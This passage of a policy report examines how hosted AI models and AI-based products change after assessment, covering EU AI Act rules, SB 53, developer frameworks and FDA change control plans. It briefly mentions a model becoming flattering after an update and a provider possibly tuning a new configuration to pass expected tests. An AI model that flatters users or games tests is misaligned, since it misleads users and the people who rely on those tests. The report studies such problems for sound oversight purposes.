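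These tests cover only the prompts the tester sends. They can miss a change that affects only long conversations, or one that the provider has released in another region. Ristea and Mavroudis also consider a provider that deliberately tunes its new configuration to match the old answers on the tests it expects. Keeping some prompts private and sending them from ordinary accounts makes such tuning harder.

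When the test finds a difference, the operator has to ask the provider what changed and check whether the app meets its rule, because a new writing style can produce a clear statistical result and have no bearing on self-harm.

### What providers promise about changes

Providers could make much of this detective work unnecessary by promising to keep models stable or to announce changes. Facchini looked for such promises in the public documents of OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral, Anthropic and Together AI, which hosts models made by others. The analysis covers 43 passages from pages accessed on 29 October 2026. One person classified them with help from a language model, so it isn't known whether a second reader would have agreed. This matters less than it would in a study of opinions, because Facchini counted only explicit statements and published the full list.

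The table shows the main results for generally available models. It omits DeepSeek, whose model Facchini used through Together AI.

| Company | Stated notice | Example from 2026 | Standard contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1 snapshot: 3 months | OpenAI may update the service. The customer may leave if this materially reduces functionality. |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months | "Reasonable" notice before discontinuation, with no number of days |
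| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1: still available | Termination on 30 days' notice. The 60-day promise isn't in the contract. |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3½ months | Google may discontinue any API at any time without liability. |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirected name | DeepSeek-V3.1: removed from shared hosting on 14 May | No guarantee of stability without a separate order form |

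Facchini could compare the stated notice period with the notice given in only two cases, OpenAI's and Mistral's. Both companies gave three months instead of the six they had stated, and OpenAI didn't explain why. Two cases can't establish how often providers break such promises, but they suggest that an auditor shouldn't plan a year's work around a notice period on a web page. Google, which had promised no notice, gave more for Gemini 2.0 Flash than either company gave for its model.

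None of the standard public contracts that Facchini examined guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, or that the provider would announce changes to it. All of them let the provider change or discontinue the service. The notice periods appear in documentation that the provider can edit at any time. A large customer may have negotiated better terms, but the operator of a small homework app probably has not.

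Notice periods also mostly concern the retirement of a model. Facchini found much vaguer statements about changes behind a name that stays in use. Mistral warns that changes can reach users of its aliases without notice. According to its documentation, OpenAI changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. That is hard to reconcile with the dozens of fingerprints that Ristea and Mavroudis collected for each model name in two months, unless most of those fingerprints reflect differences that OpenAI considers too minor to count. Anthropic did give a date for one such change. When it restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, it said that the model had a new safety filter and the same weights.

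Providers have some good reasons for keeping the right to change their systems. Facchini points to competition on capability and cost, which gives them a constant incentive to retrain and replace models. Ristea and Mavroudis mention maintenance, safety improvements, the management of computing capacity and the gradual release of new features. The safety reason is the most convincing. If a provider learns that people can get past its biological weapons filter, it should not wait 60 days to fix the problem. Keeping every old model running also takes hardware that newer models could use.

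These reasons justify changing a system quickly, but most of them don't justify keeping the change secret. A provider could repair the filter and issue a new version number the same day without explaining how the attack worked. It could tell customers that it had moved a model to other servers without describing the servers. A customer with enough bargaining power could write such disclosure into a contract, along with a fixed end date for the snapshot and a period in which both versions are available. Smaller operators would need a regulator to require these terms. Facchini reads the EU's AI Act as setting no notice period for changes to a model behind a high-risk system, even though the company selling that system has to monitor it throughout its lifetime.

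## Deciding when a change requires a new assessment

Once an operator knows that its system has changed, it has to decide whether the old assessment is still valid. Repeating every test after every edit would be safest, but few companies could afford it. Lawmakers and developers therefore set re-test triggers, which are events or thresholds that require a new test. A good trigger excludes trivial changes and includes those that could turn a pass into a fail. However, operators often can't tell which kind a change is without running at least some of the tests.

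### The EU's test for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after certain changes to systems that it classes as high-risk. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need a third-party safety assessment under EU law. Others are used for listed purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider must show in a conformity assessment that it has met requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

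Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the only user is the customer who already has it. Article 3(23), as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines this as a change after the system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

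The word "affected" in the definition is hard to apply. A vendor that retrains a hiring tool has to measure the tool's accuracy across age groups to know whether it still meets the requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page is more cautious and includes any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't override its articles. A vendor that follows the recital would reassess after almost any unplanned retraining, while one that follows the article could run a few tests first and skip the reassessment if the results hadn't changed.

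For every listed purpose except biometrics, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. In most cases, therefore, the company that would pay for a new assessment also decides whether it needs one, much as a carmaker does before seeking an extension of a vehicle approval. An authority can disagree later, but only if it learns about the change.

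Article 43(4) contains an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. Recital 128 describes this learning as automatic adaptation. Most products built on hosted language models don't fit that description, because their weights stay fixed until somebody replaces them. Their vendors have to rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes "foreseen or planned" in the initial assessment.

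It isn't clear how precise such a plan must be. A vendor could write that it will "periodically adopt improved models", which would cover nearly any change without giving an inspector useful information. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that vendors can choose strategically how broadly to draw the initial assessment. He also argues that later changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so vague wording probably wouldn't protect the vendor. US device regulators have a more developed system for such plans.

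The EU borrowed the idea of substantial modification from its product-safety law. The Commission's *Blue Guide* of 2022, as Schnurr summarises it, treats a modified product as new if three conditions are met: the change alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment didn't foresee; the hazard has changed in nature or the risk has increased; and somebody supplies the modified product or puts it into service. Under the guide, a company can treat software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. It also needn't repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect, which makes a new assessment much cheaper.

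Avoiding a full reassessment depends on being able to identify what the change didn't affect. A manufacturer that fits a stronger motor to a saw can keep its old heat-resistance test of the plastic handle. A vendor that replaces the language model in a hiring tool can keep its findings about the login page and the record-keeping, but it would have to recheck everything that depends on the model's answers, because it can't assume as safely that any of those results still hold.

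### When the EU rules start to apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the start of the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Its stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

The same amendment includes an exemption for older systems. If a vendor puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the requirements apply only if the tool's design changes significantly from that date. Once one unit has been lawfully supplied before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are exempt on the same terms. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

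This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, including any known weaknesses. But a tool that uses a hosted model can't stay the same for long. If the provider guarantees the model for only a year, the vendor will have to replace it during 2028. The amendment refers to "significant changes" in design, not to substantial modifications, and somebody will have to decide whether a forced replacement is a significant change.

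The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, lists them among planned documents, and Schnurr still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. They do not appear to have come out by early December. The draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May address a different question, which systems are high-risk, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The conformity assessment guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, includes a section on modifications.

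Schnurr suggests that the Commission should combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and don't count. The EU's official guidance on medical software already takes a similar approach, with examples and a flowchart. Its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which has a nearly identical definition, also covers software updates case by case. A company has to consider whether an update opens new routes of attack, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. This method would suit AI, though the cybersecurity thresholds wouldn't help much with discrimination.

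### The hiring tool and the hospital

Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys an AI tool for screening applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The vendor has assessed the tool for that purpose. The retailer's HR department later uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification, because the purpose, the data and the functions have all changed. The retailer then becomes the provider of the modified tool and must carry out the new assessment. The original vendor must cooperate, and the 2026 amendment added fines for vendors that don't. The Act apparently doesn't require the retailer to tell the vendor about the changes.

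Schnurr's four variants are harder. In one, the retailer uses the same tool for outside applicants to every job it advertises. The software is identical, but the vendor assessed it against a defined profile for entry-level roles, and a tool assessed for ranking shop assistants may rank accountants poorly. The wider use therefore probably changes the assessed purpose, although it stays within the same item on the Act's list. He wants guidance on this kind of expansion.

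In another variant, the retailer regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. If the vendor planned for this and set limits on how far results may move, the retraining should be routine. Without limits, each round could change how well the tool performs for different demographic groups, and the retailer might treat the retraining as maintenance because the type of data hasn't changed.

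The retailer could also adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. Even a seemingly minor change like this can affect women's chances relative to men's. Suppose 20% of men and 10% of women score above 80, while 40% of men and 32% of women score above 70. Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 raises women's shortlisting rate from half the men's rate to four-fifths of it. With other scores, the same change could harm women. The vendor can deal with this by testing the whole range of settings it offers and blocking any it hasn't tested.

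The last variant is the most relevant to general-purpose AI. The vendor replaces the model underneath the tool with a newer one, which significantly changes the tool's predictive accuracy. Schnurr leaves open whether this change is substantial, because that depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. A vendor can't assess a model that doesn't exist yet, but it can specify the tests that any replacement must pass. For example, it could run the same 5,000 old applications through both models and allow the replacement only if each group's shortlisting rate changes by no more than two percentage points. Without such a plan, a replacement that significantly changes accuracy should count as substantial. The definition doesn't depend on who made the change, so the same reasoning should apply when a model provider redirects a model name to a newer model and the vendor doesn't notice.

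Vendors often try a new model on a small share of users before switching everyone. If a hiring tool sends 5% of real applicants to the new model, those applicants can lose a job because of its output, though the vendor may call the trial research. The Act's exemption for research and testing before release excludes tests in real-world conditions. A vendor can test a high-risk system in those conditions under a separate procedure, which requires a testing plan, registration and informed consent, among other safeguards. Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether a trial inside an existing service counts as research or as use of a modified system. For applicants, it is more sensible to treat the trial as use of a modified system, since it affects them in the same way as a full launch.

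Schnurr's hospital case shows how a properly authorised change can still cause problems elsewhere. Four vendors supply AI systems to one hospital. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B suggests anaesthetic doses, with more cautious doses for patients whom A rates as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward and uses A's rating to set its alarm threshold, with looser limits for low-risk patients so that staff don't get too many alerts. System D uses C's results to help manage beds and discharges.

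The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of change in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the other vendors validated B and C with the old ratings. If the new version rates some elderly patients as lower-risk, System C will need worse readings before it raises an alarm for them. System D may then suggest discharging them sooner, even though nobody has changed C or D.

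According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft classification guidelines treat linked AI systems as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The Commission could extend this principle to modifications, so that a change to A would require a check of the whole chain. The hospital seems the obvious party to run that check, because none of the four vendors can see all the systems. It would need A's vendor to announce the update in advance and supply ratings from the old and new versions for the same patients.

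The hospital's doctors also need to know about the change. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many permitted updates alter how far users should rely on a system without requiring a new conformity assessment. They propose a separate, lower threshold for telling users. A surgeon who has learned to discount System A's ratings for patients over 80 should hear that this is no longer necessary, even if the update doesn't require a new assessment.

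### Triggers for general-purpose models

This method works less well for a general-purpose assistant, because no initial assessment has fixed its purpose. If a company builds a recruitment tool on the assistant, the company has clearly given it a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties. It is less clear what happens if HR staff start using the office assistant to compare candidates. If a provider adds tools and planning abilities, the assistant might also rank candidates as one step in a larger task that nobody thought of as recruitment.

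A provider could also bring its assistant under the high-risk rules by rewriting its sales material, without changing any software. Under the draft guidelines, as Slaughter and May explain them, an assistant counts as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses.

The Act has separate duties for the models themselves. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these since 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training on general data. Everything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. Two products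 with different version numbers would therefore be a single model if the provider built them from one pre-training run. Outsiders usually can't tell whether this is the case.

Under EU law, many versions with different weights can count as the same model, so a finding about one version may not apply to the others. The provider must still reassess the model, because the provider's duties continue for the model's whole life.

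Different guidance applies when another company modifies the model. That company may become the provider of a new model if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models). The Commission's indicative threshold is one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would need to use more than 10²⁵. If the company doesn't know the original figure, it can use one-third of 10²⁵ operations, the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, or one-third of 10²³ for smaller models. If the company does become a provider, its duties cover only the modification.

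Very few modifiers will reach this threshold. A fine-tuning run of 10²¹ operations would use one ten-thousandth of the amount in the example, yet it could be enough to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The threshold helps decide who must do the paperwork of a model provider, but it is a poor guide to whether the model has become less safe.

The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published the same month, has more sensitive triggers. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Signatories with the most capable models give the AI Office a report explaining why each model's systemic risks are acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think a change has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, a material change in how people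 use the model, and serious incidents. Better testing methods can also be a reason to update the report, even if the model hasn't changed.

If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. The Code also requires signatories to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A signatory can skip an update if the model's abilities, behavioural tendencies and conditions of use haven't changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the provision on similarly safe models applies.

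California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for new frontier models and for "substantially modified" versions of existing ones. The law doesn't define that phrase, but each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore avoid many reports by setting a high threshold, but it must do so publicly. The reports mostly disclose assessments made under the developer's own framework, so requiring a report doesn't guarantee that any particular test is run. New York modelled the final version of its RAISE Act closely on SB 53.

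Developers' own frameworks also set triggers. In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to assessing new frontier models before external release, as well as agents that substantially advance what AI can do. The commitment also covered smaller updates that bring an "unexpectedly significant" rise in capability, and changes, such as major new features, that make the earlier reports on capabilities and safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. The rule for smaller updates has the same difficulty as the AI Act's definition, because OpenAI must run some tests on an update to find out whether the rule applies.

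Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used more mechanical triggers in 2025. It required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, defined as either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which adjusts computing power for better training methods, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In February 2026 Anthropic moved to a version of the policy based on risk reports every three to six months. Regular reports make it harder for a developer to avoid an assessment by arguing that a model isn't notably better, but a report can come out some time after the model does.

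### Six changes under these rules

The table applies the rules to six common changes. The second column assumes a hiring tool that falls under the high-risk requirements, and the others assume a frontier model. The entries are judgements about likely outcomes, because regulators and courts have settled almost none of these cases.

| Change | EU high-risk test | EU rules for general-purpose models | SB 53 and RAISE | Developers' frameworks |
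|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited instructions | Only if they affect compliance or purpose, for example by adding a scoring criterion | Rarely | Probably not | Probably not |
| New filter | Possible, especially if it treats groups differently | Report update if weaker protection undermines the safety case | Unclear, since a filter may not be part of the "model" | OpenAI: yes, if the safeguards report no longer applies |
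| Retraining on fresh data | No, if planned and within limits. Otherwise likely if results shift. | Same model. Report update if abilities change materially. | Depends on the developer's own definition | Yes, if capability rises enough |
| New snapshot from the same pre-training run | Likely if accuracy or bias changes and the vendor had no plan | Same model. Report update if abilities change materially. | Depends on the developer's own definition | Yes, if capability rises enough |
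| Next-generation model | Very likely, unless the vendor had a specific plan | New model and new report | New transparency report | Yes |
| Added tools | Likely if the system gains autonomy or a new purpose | Report update if abilities change materially | Unclear | OpenAI: yes, if earlier reports no longer apply |

All these rules deal fairly well with a next-generation model, which the provider announces and which is clearly more than maintenance. They are weakest for edited instructions and new filters, though these can change an app's answers to a suicidal teenager within minutes. The rules for frontier models mostly concern catastrophic or systemic risks, so they can't be expected to catch a change in tone. But even when the model's provider has no duty to publish a new report, an operator's app may no longer meet a self-harm rule.

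The table also leaves out changes in the organisation that uses the system, which Schnurr includes among the changes that can affect compliance. If the retailer's managers used to read every rejected application and now read one in fifty, the tool's mistakes will affect more applicants, even though every software version number is the same.

### What each kind of trigger misses

Compute is the easiest trigger to apply, because the developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Regulators can therefore identify a large new model early. But some of the changes that matter most to users take very little compute. Editing the model's instructions, for example, requires no training. A large training run may also leave the behaviour in question unchanged, in which case the operator would repeat its tests unnecessarily.

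A trigger based on ability tracks the danger more closely when the concern is that a model could help somebody make a weapon. If a new version does much better on biology tasks, the earlier conclusion that the model couldn't provide serious help is out of date, however little compute the developer used. But developers have to test for ability, and a weak test can miss one that a determined user would find. Ability triggers also miss changes in how a model tends to behave. In April 2025, GPT-4o became markedly flattering, which didn't require it to become more capable. An assistant can also get worse at supporting a distressed student while its mathematics scores improve.

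For a behavioural rule, the most direct trigger is a change in the behaviour itself. The operator of the homework app could send a few hundred fixed conversations to the app every day, and start the full assessment if the rate of crisis messages moves beyond a set limit. This would catch a new filter or a redirected model name even if the provider announced nothing. It only works for behaviour the operator thought to test, and it can miss rare failures. If an update raises the rate of serious failure from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, 300 test conversations will still produce no failure about 74% of the time.

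Reassessing a system at fixed intervals means that nobody has to notice a change or argue about its importance. It also makes people look again when the system is the same but its users have changed. However, a change between two scheduled dates does not trigger a new assessment. An operator that tested chat-latest on 1 May 2026 and again six months later would have missed all five snapshot changes as they happened.

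These weaknesses mostly don't overlap, so an operator should use more than one trigger. For the homework app, a sensible minimum would be a new assessment before any planned change to the model, instructions, filters or tools that could affect the self-harm rule. The operator would also check daily for unannounced changes and reassess by a fixed date even if nothing seems to have changed. A compute trigger wouldn't be much use to the operator, which normally can't find out the figure.

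### How small changes add up

Most triggers depend on a comparison, and people naturally compare a new version with the one before it. A series of minor updates can then add up to a large change without any one of them triggering an assessment.

Suppose the original assessment found that a hiring tool shortlisted women at 95% of the rate for men, and the vendor treats any update that lowers this figure by two percentage points or less as minor. If six updates each lower it by two points, the vendor can approve all of them, even though the figure has fallen to 83%. If each update may change a result by up to *d*, then *k* updates can change it by up to *k* × *d*. Some updates will usually cancel others out. If each one is equally likely to raise or lower the result by *d*, the typical total change after *k* updates is about *d* × √*k*, or roughly seven points after twelve updates of two points.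 But the changes may well not be random, because a vendor that accepts a small loss of fairness each time to make the tool faster will keep moving the result in the same direction.

Measuring the limit from the original assessment prevents small declines from adding up without a new assessment. If the tool scored 95% in the original assessment and may fall no more than five points, a third update that brings it to 89% triggers a new assessment, even though that update was no larger than the first two.

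Comparing each new version with the original also makes gradual change easier to detect. About 90 answers from each version are usually enough to detect a rise in refusal rate from 30% to 50%. But if the rise comes in four updates of five points each, that many answers give only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting any single step. A tester who compares each version only with the one before it may find no change four times in a row and wrongly conclude that the model is stable.

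Small changes can also be harmful together even when each is harmless alone. In March, the homework app's operator might shorten the app's instructions by removing the passage on suicide, because the provider's filter already catches messages about it. In June, the provider might relax that filter after complaints about false alarms, assuming that apps for teenagers have their own instructions. Each decision was reasonable given the other protection, but the app now has neither. To catch this, the operator has to run the whole original test on the whole current app, because checking only the latest edit would miss it.

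Some existing rules already count changes cumulatively. SB 53 defines a frontier model partly by its total training compute, including later fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2025 policy compared each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, and required a new assessment after a fourfold improvement. Four successive improvements of 1.5 times would multiply to about five times and trigger an assessment, but none would have come near the threshold if each model had been compared only with its predecessor. The AI Act's definition refers to the initial conformity assessment, which suggests the same approach, but it describes "a change" in the singular and has no procedure for adding changes together.

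Schnurr proposes that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become substantial as a whole. He presents this as a safeguard alongside a fairly permissive rule for individual updates, because a strict rule could discourage companies from improving their systems. Companies would welcome a permissive rule, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared. Still, his concern about a strict rule is reasonable, because a vendor that has to repeat a costly assessment for every correction may leave a known bias in place. A periodic check would cost less, but a tool that drifts out of compliance a month after one check could stay that way until the next.

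To make the comparison, the vendor needs the test cases, grading method and answers it saved at the original assessment. It should replace this baseline only after a full new assessment. If it resets the baseline after every approved update, it will again be comparing each version only with the one before it.

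## Approving changes before they are made

A vendor that knows how it will update its product can ask a regulator to approve the updates together with the product. Medical device makers in the United States have had a procedure for this in law since December 2022. They agree with the regulator in advance on which changes they may make and which tests a new version must pass.

### When a changed device needs a new application

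The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that helps diagnose or treat patients. It evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker can use the 510(k) route if it shows that its new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The highest-risk devices generally need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. The De Novo route is for lower-risk devices with no equivalent on the market.

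A maker that used the 510(k) route has to file again before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If the device has premarket approval, the maker generally has to file a supplement to the original application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The maker records smaller changes in its own files. Retraining a diagnostic model will often require a new filing, because the maker can rarely rule out an effect on safety in advance.

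Makers therefore had good reason not to update their models. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes re-approval as slow and extremely expensive, and cites an earlier finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. Some of the others were probably too new to need one. But a model that reads scans can lose accuracy when a hospital buys different scanners or starts treating different patients, so an unchanged device can become less safe even if its maker follows every rule.

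In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets a device maker change its product without a new application if the change follows a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the FDA has authorised. The maker submits the plan with its device application, and the agency reviews the two together. Plans appeared as early as 2020, before the statute mentioned them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

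### What goes into a plan

The FDA published its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In the 2025 edition, the FDA asks for a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. A maker can propose a different approach, but must follow the plan once the FDA has authorised it.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. For example, a maker might retrain the model on new data of the same type, extend it to images from another brand of scanner, or improve results for a subgroup of the original patients. The description must also state how often the maker expects to update the model, whether a person or the software makes the change, and whether every hospital gets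 the same version. If the maker tunes the model separately for each hospital, one product name can cover dozens of versions, and the instructions at each site should describe the version used there.

In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The developers must have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. Otherwise a model could score well because it had learned the peculiarities of the test cases. Reusing a test set causes a milder form of this problem even if the maker never trains on it, because the maker keeps the versions that do well on those cases. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

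Before retraining, the maker also sets acceptance criteria in the protocol, specifying what it will measure, which statistical test it will use and what result counts as a pass. The tests must cover functions that the change might damage as well as those it should improve. The maker compares the new version with both the latest version and the original, so a series of small losses can't add up unnoticed. Section 515C has a similar safeguard for competing products. If a competitor claims that its product is equivalent to a device with a plan, the FDA compares the product with that device as it was before any changes under the plan.

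If a version fails the criteria, the maker must record the failure and not release the change. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged data file. A regulator should watch how makers use this exception, because a bad version can pass by luck if it is tested repeatedly. A bad version with a 5% chance of passing each test has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

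A new version can also be better for some patients and worse for others. González and colleagues point out that neither US nor EU rules make clear what counts as better or worse performance, and they want the maker to decide before approval what it will do in such cases. A maker that decides afterwards can choose whichever definition of improvement lets the update through.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. The maker also has to explain how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them.

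The FDA recommends that makers state on the label that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. After an update, the maker should describe on the label what changed, how the device now performs and what data it used. The label shouldn't include planned changes that haven't reached the user's version, because a clinician might rely on a function that isn't there.

A maker can't use a plan to change a device's intended use, and generally can't use one to extend the device to conditions or patients beyond those the FDA authorised. The agency thinks it could rarely judge such changes in advance. In most cases the maker also needs a new application to change the plan itself. A maker that departs from its plan risks having the device treated as "adulterated" and "misbranded", which allows the FDA to seek a seizure or an injunction.

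### An alarm that stays inside the plan, and one that doesn't

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that monitors signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants fewer false alarms. Its plan allows retraining on more data if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of real episodes that set off the alarm, stays within a fixed margin of the original. The FDA uses letters instead of numbers for these limits.

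Suppose the original software caught 460 of 500 episodes, or 92%, and the plan allows a loss of three percentage points. The retrained version catches 456 and produces a third fewer false alarms. The original alone caught 12 episodes, and the new version alone caught eight. The measured loss is 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of about one. Even the largest loss in that range is under three points, so the new version passes a non-inferiority test. The maker can update the label, tell users and release the software without asking the FDA again.

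In another version of the example, the maker retrains the model using its authorised procedure and notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins, an ability nobody had planned for. The maker wants to add this to the device's stated uses, which requires a new application. The plan has no method for testing such predictions, and clinicians might treat a patient differently after an early warning than after an alarm.

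A maker can also fall outside its plan by testing an approved change in a way the plan doesn't set out. In the FDA's ventilator example, the plan covers retraining for a particular group of patients, but the maker has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding which answers are correct). The maker then needs a new application, even if the new standard is better.

### How makers have used the plans

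Few makers of AI devices have adopted predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (2026), identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers to adoption have not yet been identified. Some makers may not intend to change their models much.

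*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of radiology devices, found faster growth. It used FDA data up to April 2026 and counted 34 radiology AI devices with change control plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. It also counted 170 devices with plans across all medical fields, apparently including devices without AI. Most of the planned changes in radiology involved retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm, which are the narrow, testable changes that the FDA asked for.

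Outsiders can't see enough of the plans to judge them well. Dabek and colleagues found that 90% of the 43 devices had a public list of planned changes, but only 72% had public information on all four elements: the list, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the maker would notify users. Among those with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions and 30% on writing to users directly. The radiology review found that the public summaries described neither continuous performance monitoring nor thresholds at which a decline in performance would lead to retraining, though the confidential plans may contain both.

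One update has been publicly described in detail. Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised it with a change plan in 2024. For version 2, the developers added a second type of neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. The original model still handles patients with no lung capacity measurement. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

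Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, as version 2 identified three more of the 83 patients with the disease. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly cleared, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. These gains are too small to show that version 2 is better, but the plan required only non-inferiority, with a margin of ten percentage points. Version 2 passed easily, since the lower ends of the 95% intervals were a loss of 1.2 points in sensitivity and 0.5 in specificity.

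The example shows that a plan can cover a substantial change to a model's architecture if the model's purpose stays narrow. However, ten points is a wide margin for software that finds only 41% of cases, even though the plan also held version 2 to the original's performance targets. The same 300 patients had been in the study that supported the original authorisation. The developers kept them out of the training data but already knew how version 1 had performed on them. The test of version 2 also used stored scans, and following the patients of doctors who use version 2 would give better evidence.

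### Why general-purpose models don't fit

The alarm's maker can measure most of what matters about it, such as missed episodes, false alarms and delays. But people use a general-purpose assistant for thousands of tasks, from tax questions to coping with grief, and its provider could write acceptance criteria for only a small share of them. A new version could meet all the criteria and still be worse than the old one at a task they don't cover.

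The alarm's maker also knows before retraining that it wants fewer false alarms, whereas a language model's provider usually wants a new version to be better at many things at once and learns about some of the changes only from users. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), which discusses an EU proposal to adopt such plans, notes that even makers of medical devices with innovative AI often can't anticipate future changes when they apply. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) states that an authorised US plan doesn't permit "unrestricted model replacement". For many products built on a language model, replacing that model is the most important update.

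Criteria are also harder to write for conversations. With an alarm, the harm is a missed episode. An assistant can harm a patient by leaving out a warning or reassuring someone who should be worried, even if everything it says is true. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues that acceptance criteria should follow from a device's design requirements, and that the FDA hasn't explained how makers should write those requirements for generative AI. She says this question arguably should have come before any discussion of how to assess the devices. The criticism is fair, because the modification protocol is of little use to a maker that can't define what counts as passing.

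A device maker often doesn't control the language model its product runs on. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that such a model may determine what the device refuses to answer and how it formats its output, while the device maker may know little about how the model works. Relying on another company's model also makes it harder to keep test data separate from training data. Unlike a company that trains its own model, the device maker can't check whether the provider trained the latest version on the device maker's test questions.

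Model providers could still use change plans for parts of the system other than the model's weights. For example, OpenAI's speed increase for GPT-5.2 had a narrow purpose that the company knew in advance. A provider could promise to release that kind of change only if the old and new configurations give statistically indistinguishable answers to a fixed set of prompts. For a filter update, it could set limits such as how many harmless requests the new filter may block.

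A narrow product built on a general-purpose model is easier to plan for than the model itself. A vendor can define what a hospital assistant is for and what it must never do, even if it can't define either for the underlying model.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

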